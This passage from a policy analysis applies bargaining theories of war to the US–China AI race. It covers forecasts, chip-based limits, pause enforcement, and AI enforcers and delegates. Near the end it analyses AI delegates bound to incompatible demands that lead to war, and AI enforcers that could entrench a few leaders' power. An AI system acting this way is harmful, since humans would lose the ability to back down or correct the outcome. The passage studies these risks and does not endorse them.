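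Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that the theorem rests on the odd assumption that one state can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. They show that in the usual take-it-or-leave-it model, war breaks out exactly when both sides are optimistic. In the running example, A counts as optimistic if it is strong, and B counts as optimistic if it thinks there is less than a 60% chance that A is strong.

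Fey and Ramsay had already objected to that model. Once A refuses the low offer, B knows that A is strong, and B would rather concede 0.8 than fight, but the rules give B no chance to say so. If the two states had a hotline, one of them would use it. This is a good point about the eve of war, though if B always raised its offer after a refusal, a weak A would refuse too. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) adds that where either state can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

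An AI race looks more like Slantchev and Tarar's case than the dice game, because a government that stops racing does not stop its rival, whereas Alice can always prevent the bet by declining it. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defended differing priors as a useful way to study how rational opponents might settle a disagreement during a war. Differing priors also seem useful here, because two governments have no past race to superintelligence from which they could have learned the same lesson.

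The choice between the two theories may matter less than the argument suggests. Fey and Ramsay prove that a model with rational states and differing priors is equivalent to one in which the states share a prior but make mistakes with their evidence, so an outsider who saw only the states' actions could not tell which was true. An AI adviser could help more if the states are making mistakes, since it might catch them.

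### Unknown odds, delay and unforeseen events

Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people often dislike a gamble more when they do not know its odds. This aversion can make peace easier. Suppose both states think the chance that A's system works is somewhere between 10% and 90%, and each judges war by its own worst case. A would then accept as little as 0.53 and B would concede up to 0.97, making the bargaining range more than twice as wide as before.

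*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes a related argument about AI. Even experts disagree about what current systems can do, governments do not know what their rivals have stolen, and weapons often perform unpredictably in real wars. No state can therefore be confident of winning, which should make rivals more willing to cooperate. The essay also warns that a state convinced it was losing might resort to extreme measures. Its case for cooperation depends on leaders recognising how little they know, since this uncertainty will not sway two governments that are each sure of winning.

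Disliking unknown odds can also lead a government to reject an agreement. Suppose a government would gain 3 points from a cap on training if advanced AI turns out to be dangerous, and lose 2 if not. It thinks the chance of danger is between 30% and 80%. At the midpoint, 55%, the cap has an expected value of 0.75 points, but at 30% the expected value is −0.5. A government that judges the cap by its worst case, and treats racing as the default, will refuse to sign.

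A government might also decide to wait. If it puts the chance of danger at 55% and expects to know the answer in a year, signing now is worth 0.75, while waiting and signing only if AI proves dangerous is worth 0.55 × 3 = 1.65. Waiting is then better unless the loss from another year of racing exceeds 0.9. That loss may be far larger if the evidence of danger comes from a disaster. A one-year cap that either side could decline to renew would remove much of the reason to wait, because the government could find out the answer without racing in the meantime.

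Differing beliefs make delay more attractive to both sides. In the earlier disagreement, suppose a test next year will show whether A's system works, and the two states will then settle for shares equal to their chances of winning. A expects 0.87 from that settlement and B expects 0.37. Together they expect 1.24 of a prize worth 1, so they will wait unless they would lose more than 0.24 between them by doing so. The economist Muhamet Yildiz called this "waiting to persuade" in 2004. The news may not settle the dispute, either. *Learning to Fight* (Fey, 2015) shows that a single noisy report about relative strength can make war more likely.

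Finally, an agreement cannot set terms for events that nobody has imagined, and even foreseeable change is hard to handle. Suppose two states cap training runs at 10^26 operations. If efficiency keeps growing about sixfold a year, then after two years a run at the cap will achieve what would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the start. The states could lower the cap on a fixed schedule, but they would have to guess the rate of progress, and a new method might make operations the wrong thing to count. If they leave the terms for later talks, each has to worry about who will be stronger by then. Short agreements with regular reviews seem better suited to AI than one permanent treaty, though they give each side less to rely on.

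### Is it safer to move quickly or slowly?

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend and so assume the worst. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba under deep uncertainty. A faster race would shorten the dangerous period if governments could follow each other's progress through published tests, the size of computing projects and similar signs. AGI might then reduce misunderstanding further by showing leaders how a rival would probably interpret a blockade or a sanction.

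Kreps's argument is stronger for private information, such as a rival's intentions and hidden models, than for the arrival date of AGI. Uncertainty about the date is less of an obstacle to agreement as long as both sides agree on the odds. Nor would a faster race necessarily make rivals more open. The leading American companies have lately moved fast while keeping their strongest models to themselves, which has made their progress hard for outsiders to judge.

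Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. He writes in the same collection that companies used to hold some models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks with a new model before its release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. He also fears that the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. The United States and the Soviet Union took years to develop shared ideas about deterrence, and they set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis alarmed them.

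This is a serious problem for Kreps, because rivals need time to form a common view of the odds. A short race leaves less time for misjudgement, but also less time to compare evidence, try out an incident channel or learn how the other side thinks. The two do agree that governments should be able to observe progress and share ways of testing models, and neither measure requires a faster race.

Mueller's chapter argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI and expect from it, and is less concerned with the true pace of development. Leaders might attack a rival's project because they think it is about to produce an unbeatable weapon, even if no such weapon is possible, or they might do nothing about a real threat. Mueller notes that China's leaders could be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and use it better. They could also doubt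 that Washington would be able to control what an American company had built. An American forecast that assumed China saw the race as Silicon Valley does could then be wrong about Beijing even if it was right about the technology.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, supports this last point. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. It also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence without unacceptable sacrifices. If the two governments disagree about how easily a state could do that, they may disagree about the balance of power even when they agree about what AI can do.

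CNAS divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases could blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. That would be a problem for any treaty whose terms change when one side reaches AGI, because the two sides might argue for months about whether it had happened. A bet on something narrower, such as a score on an agreed test, would be easier to settle. CNAS recommends that the United States develop technical ways to track inputs to AGI and performance thresholds, which could help with such a test. But it also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first, which gives China a reason to hide its results.

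### What one side's advisers made of the same evidence

RAND has tested some of these decisions in role-play. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the US president in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it said amounted to AGI, and asked the government for support.

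Participants had to judge whether either technical claim was true, and they wanted the government to have the staff and tools to do so. They also disagreed about what would follow. Those who worried most about falling behind China favoured speeding up American work or hindering China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Those who expected a large advantage from being first wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant cutting short normal government procedures. Estimates of how much time was left depended on how each person defined AGI.

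These participants were on the same side and had the same scenario, so secret intelligence is unlikely to explain the split. They brought different expectations, much as Smith and Stam assume states do. The exercise was not designed to test this, and it had no Chinese team to bargain with. Still, if advisers to one president differ this much, two rival governments seem unlikely to agree.

Formal models of the race often leave out this problem. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. They conclude that incentives will favour racing until the countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. They explain why that knowledge would be valuable, but not how two governments with different expectations would gain it.

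### Forecasts that both sides could believe

An AI forecasting system might help to supply it. In the earlier example, A put the chance of success at 90% and B put it at 10%. Suppose a system reports that A's new AI will work, and both states believe that such reports are right 80% of the time. A's estimate rises to 97% and B's to 31%. They still disagree, but their estimates are now close enough for a deal, because A will accept anything above about 0.7919 and B will concede up to about 0.7923. A report that the AI will fail would also open a narrow range for a deal, on much worse terms for A.

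Now suppose that each state has its own system and trusts only that one. A's system predicts success, which again raises A's estimate to 97%, but B's system predicts failure, which lowers B's estimate to 3%. A now wants at least 0.79 and B will concede at most 0.71, so the gap between them has doubled from 0.04 to 0.08, even though both systems are fairly accurate. Each state would do better to treat the other system's forecast as evidence too, as Alice does with Bob's willingness to play. But each has reason to suspect that the other published its forecast to get better terms.

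Negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s at the United Nations talks on the Law of the Sea. They had to decide what companies should pay to mine metal-rich lumps from the deep ocean floor, and nobody had run such a mine. India, speaking for developing countries, wanted a fee of $60 million per site before mining began, while the United States wanted no initial fee. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model of the costs and profits of a typical mine, and delegates began to use it to test each other's proposals.

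Roger Fisher and William Ury tell the story in their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. The Indian delegate learned from the model that companies would have to pay his fee about five years before they earned anything. At a 15% cost of capital, $60 million paid that early is equivalent to about $121 million when revenue starts, a burden that would have made mining nearly impossible. The Americans, who had relied largely on figures from mining companies, learned that a mine could afford some initial fee. Both sides changed their positions without having to say that the other had won.

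James Sebenius, who served on the American delegation and later wrote a study of the talks, says the model came to work almost as a mediator. It was American and partly funded by the American government, so delegates had reason to be suspicious. But its makers were academics who had published their assumptions, and its results were awkward for both sides. Delegates could also question the team at seminars that religious groups organised away from the formal sessions.

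The 1982 convention then spread the remaining risk. Under one of its payment options, the international authority's share of a mine's profits would rise from 35% to as much as 70% as the mine became more profitable. Countries could accept this whether they expected seabed mining to earn large profits or small ones. The arrangement was similar to the bet described above, in which the terms depend on who turns out to be right.

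The forecasts were inaccurate. Forty years later, no commercial mine had opened. The United States had also refused to sign the convention because of its seabed provisions. A shared model can help negotiators agree even if the model is wrong, but it cannot make a government accept a treaty it dislikes for other reasons.

A shared model of AI progress would be harder to build. Mining costs were uncertain, but they were not military secrets. The best data on AI come from inside a few companies, and Beijing would have even more reason to distrust a model that used American companies' data than Indian delegates had to distrust MIT. Kreps suggests that governments and companies keep their own simulation systems but agree on the inputs, the format of the results and ways to stress-test them. If an American and a Chinese system gave different results, the two teams could change one assumption at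 a time, such as how much AI speeds up AI research, to find which one caused the difference. She acknowledges that such systems could also reinforce mistaken assumptions. A shared error would make it easier for two governments to agree, at least until events exposed it.

Some agreements need little forecasting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes. The paper is about American strategy, but the same reasoning would favour measures such as an incident channel, which is useful whether AGI arrives in two years or twenty.

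For anything that depends more on the pace of progress, the two governments could begin by building a public record of forecasts. Each would have its own system forecast the same events, such as next quarter's scores on agreed tests, and both would publish the results. With 100 questions, it would be hard to tell a system that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, because a gap that size could easily be luck, but with 400 the difference would be fairly clear. A good record would give each side a reason to listen to the other's forecasts, though success at predicting next quarter's scores would not prove that a system could predict AGI.

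## Can AI make promises credible when power is shifting?

Two governments could agree on every forecast and still fail to reach a deal if they expect one of them to become much stronger soon. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything.

### Why full information is not enough

Suppose states A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. A would win a war this year with probability 0.3 and a war next year with a higher probability, p2, because its new AI systems will be ready by then. A war this year would decide who gets both prizes, and a war in either year would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

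If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. Next year A could get p2 − 0.1 by fighting and will not accept less, which leaves B with at most 1 − (p2 − 0.1), or 1.1 − p2. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.1 − p2 to B, which is at least as good as war only if p2 is 0.8 or less.

If p2 is 0.9, war this year leaves A with 0.5 and B with 1.3. Both would do better if B took all of this year's prize and 0.4 of next year's, since B would then have 1.4 and A 0.6. But next year A could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would leave B no more than 0.2. B needs at least 0.3 of next year's prize to choose peace this year, and A cannot credibly promise the missing 0.1. Both states already know these numbers, so an AI analyst would have nothing useful to tell them.

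Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the amount one state can secure by force rises by more than peace would save. In the example, A can secure 0.5 now and p2 − 0.1 next year, and peace would save 0.2, so the threshold for p2 is again 0.8.

A longer future makes the problem worse. In the two-year example, A's chance of winning has to rise by more than 50 percentage points to rule out peace. A rise of just over 11 points would be enough if the prize recurred every year forever, the two states cared about later years almost as much as the present one, and war still destroyed a tenth of the total. This is because A can hand over at most this year's prize before it becomes strong, and that prize is a smaller share of the total when more years follow. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a long future made restraint easier because it left time to punish a cheat.

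Powell thinks that accounts based on private information misread some wars. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made repeated concessions to find out. It went to war once it had learned enough to decide that it was unwilling to satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east that "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Long civil wars are also hard to explain by private information. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew each other's strength well.

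Historical evidence is hard to interpret because shifting power and private information usually occur together. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, separated them in the laboratory. Conflict became much more common when players faced a commitment problem. Adding private information while power was shifting made no significant difference, though it may matter a good deal when power is stable. Quek also compared the results with Japan's decisions before it attacked the United States in 1941. The players could lose only a few dollars and answered to no army or public, so the experiment is better evidence for the theory's logic than for what a government would do. In other laboratory games, breakdowns were more common when players expected a longer future, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

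### How large would the shift be?

Some writers expect advanced AI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists ways this might happen, including new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and highly effective influence operations. In the example, A would then be certain to win next year and would lose nothing by fighting, so it could take the whole of the second prize. Peace would be worth at most 1 to B, less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting now.

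Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible. Fearon, whose theory of war opened this report, is more sceptical. In his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that two nuclear powers could still destroy each other's cities even if one had superintelligence. To remove that threat to itself, the state with superintelligence would need either a strike that completely disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions.

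The weaker side would also have time to respond, and many of its options do not need advanced AI. It could build decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks or keep missile submarines in large lakes. If the stronger side's missile defence became very good, the weaker side could try to smuggle a bomb into the other country. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with its rivals but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons.

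If Fearon is right, the example changes in two ways. First, B's nuclear weapons may let it keep the 0.3 of next year's prize that it needs, however good A's AI becomes, in which case peace is always possible. Second, each side would lose far more than 0.1 by going to war. If each lost 0.2, B would expect only 1.2 from fighting now and at least 1.2 from the best peaceful deal, even if A were certain to win a war next year.

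His argument is less reassuring about smaller stakes. He accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war to keep, and that a Chinese attack on Taiwan might benefit from better targeting. Power could therefore shift a great deal in one dispute even if it hardly shifts where national survival is at stake. A form of attack that is less harmful to both sides also lowers the threshold. If B could settle both years by sabotage that left each side 0.05 worse off, peace would be possible only if p2 were 0.7 or less, though sabotage would be less likely than war to produce a lasting settlement.

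Keeping a nuclear deterrent safe from AI would be expensive, and Powell shows that this expense can be a reason for war. If each state had to spend 0.1 a year on deterring the other, two years of peace would cost them 0.4 together, while a war that removed the need for deterrence would cost 0.2. Nuclear war is far too destructive for saving this expense to be a likely motive between the United States and China, but the expense is a reason to value agreed limits on arms.

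As Mueller points out, leaders act on what they believe, so a government that did not find Fearon's technical case convincing could still attack to save its deterrent.

### Slowing the shift, or sharing what causes it

A slower shift can make peace possible even if the final balance of power is the same. If the example had a third year, with another prize of 1, B would expect 0.7 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.0 from fighting at the start. If A's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 in the second year and stays there, A can secure 1.7 of the last two prizes. Peace is then worth at most 1.3 to B, which is less than B expects from fighting. If A's chance instead rises to 0.5 in the second year and 0.9 in the third, then at the start of the second year A can secure only 0.9 of the last two prizes. B can get up to 2.1 from peace, so it has no reason to attack.

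A has a reason to agree to go slowly, since war at the start would be bad for it too. But once the dangerous first year has passed, A would gain by speeding up again. A promise to go slowly is therefore as hard to believe as a promise to share the prize, unless B can check whether A is keeping it and respond in time.

The rising state could instead give its rival some of the technology. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a technology race in which new discoveries can harm everyone and the first to reach a major milestone gains a large advantage. The laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries.

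Money does not work as well as shared knowledge. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is too far ahead for the laggard to rejoin the race. If it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

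Sharing would also solve the problem in the two-year example. Suppose A gives B enough technology this year to lower p2 from 0.9 to 0.8. A can then get only 0.7 by fighting next year, which leaves B the 0.3 it needs. A ends up with 0.7 in total, more than the 0.5 it would expect from a war this year. B no longer has to rely on a promise for the missing 0.1, because A cannot take the knowledge back.

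Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, a deal may be possible only if the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind. A distant laggard cannot pressure the leader enough to make it share, while one that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. Outside estimates put China's best models some months behind America's, but nobody knows whether that gap is in the range where a deal may be possible.

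Their historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though alliances with nuclear powers also contributed to this. Critics say the civilian help spread weapons technology. That criticism would apply more strongly to AI, since the same model may design medicines and find flaws in a power grid. Chips are particularly awkward to trade. Powell shows that a concession that strengthens the other side can lead to further demands and eventually to war, and gives Czechoslovakia in 1938 as an example. The chip sales in the earlier package deal would be such a concession.

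### Limits built into chips

If A's promise to go slowly is not credible, A's chips might enforce the limit. *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that each carry a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The second processor could report what the chip has done or block computations that break agreed rules. In the example, the rules would have to stop A from training any system that would raise p2 above 0.8.

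Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs, neither of which would trust the other's chips, could each build a security processor to the same specification and put both processors in every device. The device would lock if the two gave different outputs, so each bloc could trust it without trusting the other's processor. The blocs would still need a case they both trusted, or two cases, one inside the other.

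They would also have to watch the factories. If inspectors took apart one device in every thousand, chosen at random, and a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 63%.

That might deter a state from building a secret cluster out of altered chips. It would do much less to stop a state from altering a single device, which could be enough to extract a powerful model. The two blocs would also need to account for existing chips that lack the second processor. The technology is not ready, and its developers said in 2025 that it might take several years.

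### Why a pause gets harder to enforce

Limits on training may become harder to enforce the longer they last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop developing more capable models but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. If the follower starts cheating on the first day of the pause, it takes 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its original lag because it makes most of its early progress by copying the leader and has less left to copy as the gap closes. If it starts cheating two years into the pause, it has many more chips and needs only 5.7 months. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

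Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating if the other country doesn't respond, and 1 for an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detecting it in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or 32%. Fairly light monitoring is enough if inspectors have 12 months to detect cheating, but they need about twice as much monitoring if they have 5.7 months. After month 18.9, monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

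| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Follower does as much safety research as the leader, with verification | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the direction of the result is more useful than the dates, which are not forecasts. In Powell's account, war follows a shift in power that both sides can see coming. In Gan's model, the visible gap between the two countries stays the same throughout the pause, but each becomes able to break out faster. A government that looked only at the capabilities of each side's AI systems would miss this change.

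The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated for all 36 months of a planned pause would pass the leader's frozen position, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting. So the clock matters most if even a temporary lead is useful, for example in an attack.

A threat to restart can also lack credibility. If a race would very probably end in catastrophe, the leader may prefer to keep waiting even after it catches its rival cheating. In a scenario where an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, Gan finds that the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research and the agreement can hold only until month 10.4.

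Gan's test is hard to meet for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China to pause for five years from 2035. (The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group.) In the model, the time needed to catch up stops falling if neither side adds computing power. A treaty that limited chips as well as training would therefore last longer, but both sides would give up more, because hospitals and businesses also use chips. In Gan's results, sharing technology to help B keep up makes a preventive attack less attractive, but it also leaves A less time to respond if B breaks out of a pause.

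### Can a state show that it would hold back?

Suppose the United States is about to gain the advantage and nothing can stop it. Patell and Guest ask how it could convince a rival that it would not use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Their answer depends partly on how sure the rival is of the danger.

In the example, suppose B thinks that next year either A will be certain to win a war at no cost or the balance of power will be unchanged. If it is unchanged, A can secure only 0.2 of next year's prize, so B can keep up to 0.8. B therefore prefers war now only if it puts the chance of the first outcome above 62.5%. For that outcome to happen, a decisive advantage has to be possible, A has to get it, and A has to want to use it against B. If B puts each of these at 80%, given the ones before it, the combined chance is 51% and peace is possible. At 90% each, the combined chance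 is 73% and B attacks. A modest reassurance could therefore be enough to stop a rival near the threshold from attacking.

Reassuring a rival is harder than threatening it. Spending money or moving troops often shows that a state is willing to fight. But an aggressive A gains even more than a peaceful A from avoiding an attack this year, because it plans to take everything next year. It would therefore spend at least as much as a peaceful A to reassure B, so B can't tell from the spending which kind of state A is.

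A penalty for breaking the promise can make it credible if the penalty exceeds what A would gain by breaking it. With p2 at 0.9, A would gain 0.1 next year by refusing to leave B its 0.3, so a penalty worth more than 0.1 would be enough. If A had a decisive advantage, it would gain 0.3, and the penalty would have to be larger than that. Damage to A's reputation abroad would matter little by then, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

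Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place something valuable in the hands of a third party, which would keep or destroy it if the United States broke its word. Computer chips might work better than money, because a sum that is large today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. The United States could keep many of its chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rival. A very powerful United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it launched the attack.

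They also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and systems that would disable American data centres if the United States struck first. Both designs need a machine that can tell who attacked whom, and each government would have reasons to deceive it. A simpler rule, such as one that stops a missile from entering a certain country's airspace, would be easier to check, but it would have limited value if the United States had other weapons without the restriction.

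Legal limits have similar gaps. Patell and Guest discuss giving Congress more say over the use of force, but note that one past bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation lasting more than a week. An attack by AI might be over within hours, too quickly to meet that definition. A later president could also have different aims from the one who made the promise, and gaining great power might change even the same president's aims.

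### Letting AI enforce the agreement

Some people who write about AI safety would go further and have AI systems enforce the terms. Rival great powers have no court or police force above them because none would trust another body with enough weapons to control them. Supporters think an AI system could be more trustworthy than any human institution if its builders could guarantee that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. The rivals' own AI systems might jointly train the enforcer and check each other's work.

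Supporters point out that the American states once gave control of their armed forces to a federal government. Rivals could also start with a small agreement and add to it, rather than hand over everything at once. Verification need not be perfect if the alternative is bad enough.

In the two-year example, the enforcer would have to make A lose more than 0.1 if it broke the deal next year, when A has its new systems. By then, an enforcer built this year might be weaker than A. The rivals could let the enforcer improve itself, but they would then have to trust versions of it that do not yet exist. B would also have to hold off attacking while the two sides built the enforcer.

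Critics object that higher stakes could push states towards war before they settle, because the prospect of losing would become intolerable. They also question whether AI would improve cooperation before it enables someone to take everything. Supporters concede that faster change makes promises harder to keep, but expect the danger to push governments to negotiate. Both effects are plausible, and no evidence shows which would be stronger. A trustworthy enforcer would be most useful before the shift in power, but AI capable of doing the job may arrive only with the shift.

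Even AI systems that successfully enforced an agreement could make a bad settlement permanent. They would serve whoever held power when the agreement was made. If they were loyal to a few leaders, those leaders could divide the benefits among themselves and leave everyone else with no way to change the terms.

### When both sides bind themselves

A state that can use AI to make binding promises can also use it to make binding threats. Suppose war would give A 0.5 of a prize and B 0.3, as in this report's first example, so both sides would prefer a deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. Each side wants the better end of that range, so A programs its AI delegate never to accept less than 0.65, and B programs its own never to accept less than 0.45. Either demand would be reasonable alone, but together they add up to 1.1, more than the whole prize. Human diplomats could back down with some embarrassment,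 but if the AI delegates could not, the two sides would go to war.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how AI systems that make only credible commitments and have no private information could end up making incompatible demands. Before they bargain, each system can bind itself to a rule, learn about the other's rules or wait until it has thought more. The rules can depend on what the other side does. For example, a system might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise insist on half. A system might also refuse to learn what its opponent has committed to, so that the opponent gains nothing by committing first. If both refuse, they may discover too late that their demands clash.

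DiGiovanni and Clifton avoided this difficulty in their earlier result by considering only equilibria. In the newer model, DiGiovanni does not assume that the two sides will reach an equilibrium. That seems right for a first negotiation between two new AI systems, which would have no shared history on which to base their expectations.

One remedy is for both sides to agree in advance on a less destructive way to settle a clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the sides would act that leaves neither worse off, and may leave both better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, A and B could commit their delegates to hold a lottery wherever they would have fought, with the same odds as the war. A would win the prize with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Each would expect 0.1 more than from fighting.

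The two sides still have to agree on the lottery. B might insist on even odds, which would restart the original quarrel. The two sides might also make tougher demands because a clash would harm them less.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a result that avoids the first problem. It shows that agents who can read each other's strategies can each have a reason to adopt rules that limit their losses, without first agreeing on what would be fair. If both do so, each gets at least as much as it would from the efficient agreement it likes least. An agreement is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

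How much protection this gives depends on which agreements are possible. An ordinary war would leave A with 0.5 and B with 0.3. If the only possible agreements give A either 0.55 or 0.65 and B the rest, then A is sure of at least 0.55 and B of at least 0.35, so both do better than in a war. But if the sides could divide the prize in any way, the efficient agreement that each likes least would give it nothing. The guarantee would then rule out mutual annihilation, which is worse than getting nothing, but not an ordinary war.

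The result also requires both sides to commit independently, to know each other's payoffs and to be certain that each commitment is real. It assumes that neither side expects the other to bargain harder because of the new rules. Governments could not meet these conditions today. They could still take the simpler precaution of requiring any AI delegate to consult a human before acting when demands clash, though this would make its threats less credible.

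### Advice and enforcement

An AI adviser could help states manage a shift in power without binding anyone. It could work out how quickly A can grow before B would rather fight, how much technology A would have to share, or how large a penalty would deter A from cheating. It could also schedule inspections and reviews early enough to leave time to respond. The aim would be self-enforcing terms, under which each side does better at every stage by keeping to the agreement than by breaking it.

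In the two-year example with p2 at 0.9, no such terms exist until something changes the balance of power or the cost of breaking the deal. A will still leave B only 0.2 next year, less than the 0.3 B needs, however well an AI negotiator drafts the treaty. The AI can recommend that A hand over technology or place chips abroad, but A's government has to carry out those steps.

An agreement signed by an AI delegate has the same limit. A government can ignore what its delegate agreed to, replace the delegate or change its instructions. To bind itself through AI, the government would have to give up control of something it could not easily take back, such as the locks on its weapons. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

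## Do clearer estimates of relative power ease rivalry or sharpen it?

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually start when two states disagree about their relative strength, and end once fighting has shown them who is stronger. If he was right, anything that helps both sides measure the balance of power should make war less likely. The private-information example supports this, since telling B how strong A is removes the 30% risk of war. Kreps's case for a faster and more open race to AGI rests on a similar hope. But a clearer estimate can also give a state a new reason to fight.

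### A forecast that triggers an attack

In the two-year example, a war this year would decide who gets both prizes. A would win with probability 0.3, and B's expected payoff from fighting is 1.3. Suppose A's chance of winning next year is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, depending on whether its new AI systems work, and neither state knows which. If they stay at peace, A can let B have all of this year's prize. Next year B can keep up to 0.8 if the systems fail and up to 0.2 if they work, or up to 0.5 on average. Peace can therefore give B up to 1.5, which is more than it expects from fighting, so they can avoid a war.

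If both states now receive an accurate forecast that the systems will fail, peace is still possible. If the forecast is instead that A's chance will rise to 0.9, peace is worth at most 1.2 to B, so B attacks. A's average chance of 0.6 was below the threshold of 0.8 that follows from Powell's condition, but 0.9 is above it. The forecast has therefore raised the risk of war from zero to 50%. Since a war destroys 0.2, the two states together lose 0.1 on average.

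They would do better to agree not to find out whether the systems would work, but B would be tempted to find out in secret. Suppose they agree that B gets all of this year's prize and that next year A gets only what it could secure by fighting. If B secretly learned that the systems would work, it would attack and get 1.3 instead of the 1.2 it would get by keeping to the deal. If it learned that they would fail, it would keep to the deal and get 1.8. B would average 1.55, compared with 1.5 if it didn't find out. A's average would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, so it would refuse these terms if it suspected that B had a good AI analyst.

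A less accurate forecast can be safer than a more accurate one. B attacks only if it puts the chance that A's systems will work above about 83%. If B starts from even odds, a forecast that is right 80% of the time can't make it that confident, but one that is right 85% of the time can. In the 85% case, 15% of the resulting attacks would be on a state whose systems were going to fail anyway. In the private-information example, the AI analyst reduced the risk of war only once its accuracy passed about 78%, so 85% accuracy would lower the risk there but raise it here.

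### Intelligence that encourages a gamble

Better information can raise the risk of war even when power is stable. In the private-information example, B thought that A was probably weak and gambled on a low offer. Suppose B instead thinks there is a 70% chance that A is strong. Without intelligence, B makes the safe offer of 0.8 and there is no war. But if an AI analyst that is right 80% of the time reports that A is weak, B lowers its estimate that A is strong to 37% and makes the low offer. The analyst will mistake a strong A for a weak one in 14% of all cases, and each of these mistakes leads to war.

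B would still want the analyst, because the analyst raises B's average return from 0.20 to about 0.24. But a fairly good analyst makes a cautious state bolder, though a perfect one would do no harm here. *Arms, Intelligence, and War* (2012), by the political scientists Philip Arena and Scott Wolford, presents a formal model of how intelligence and arming affect this kind of bargaining. In the model, better intelligence does not always make war less likely.

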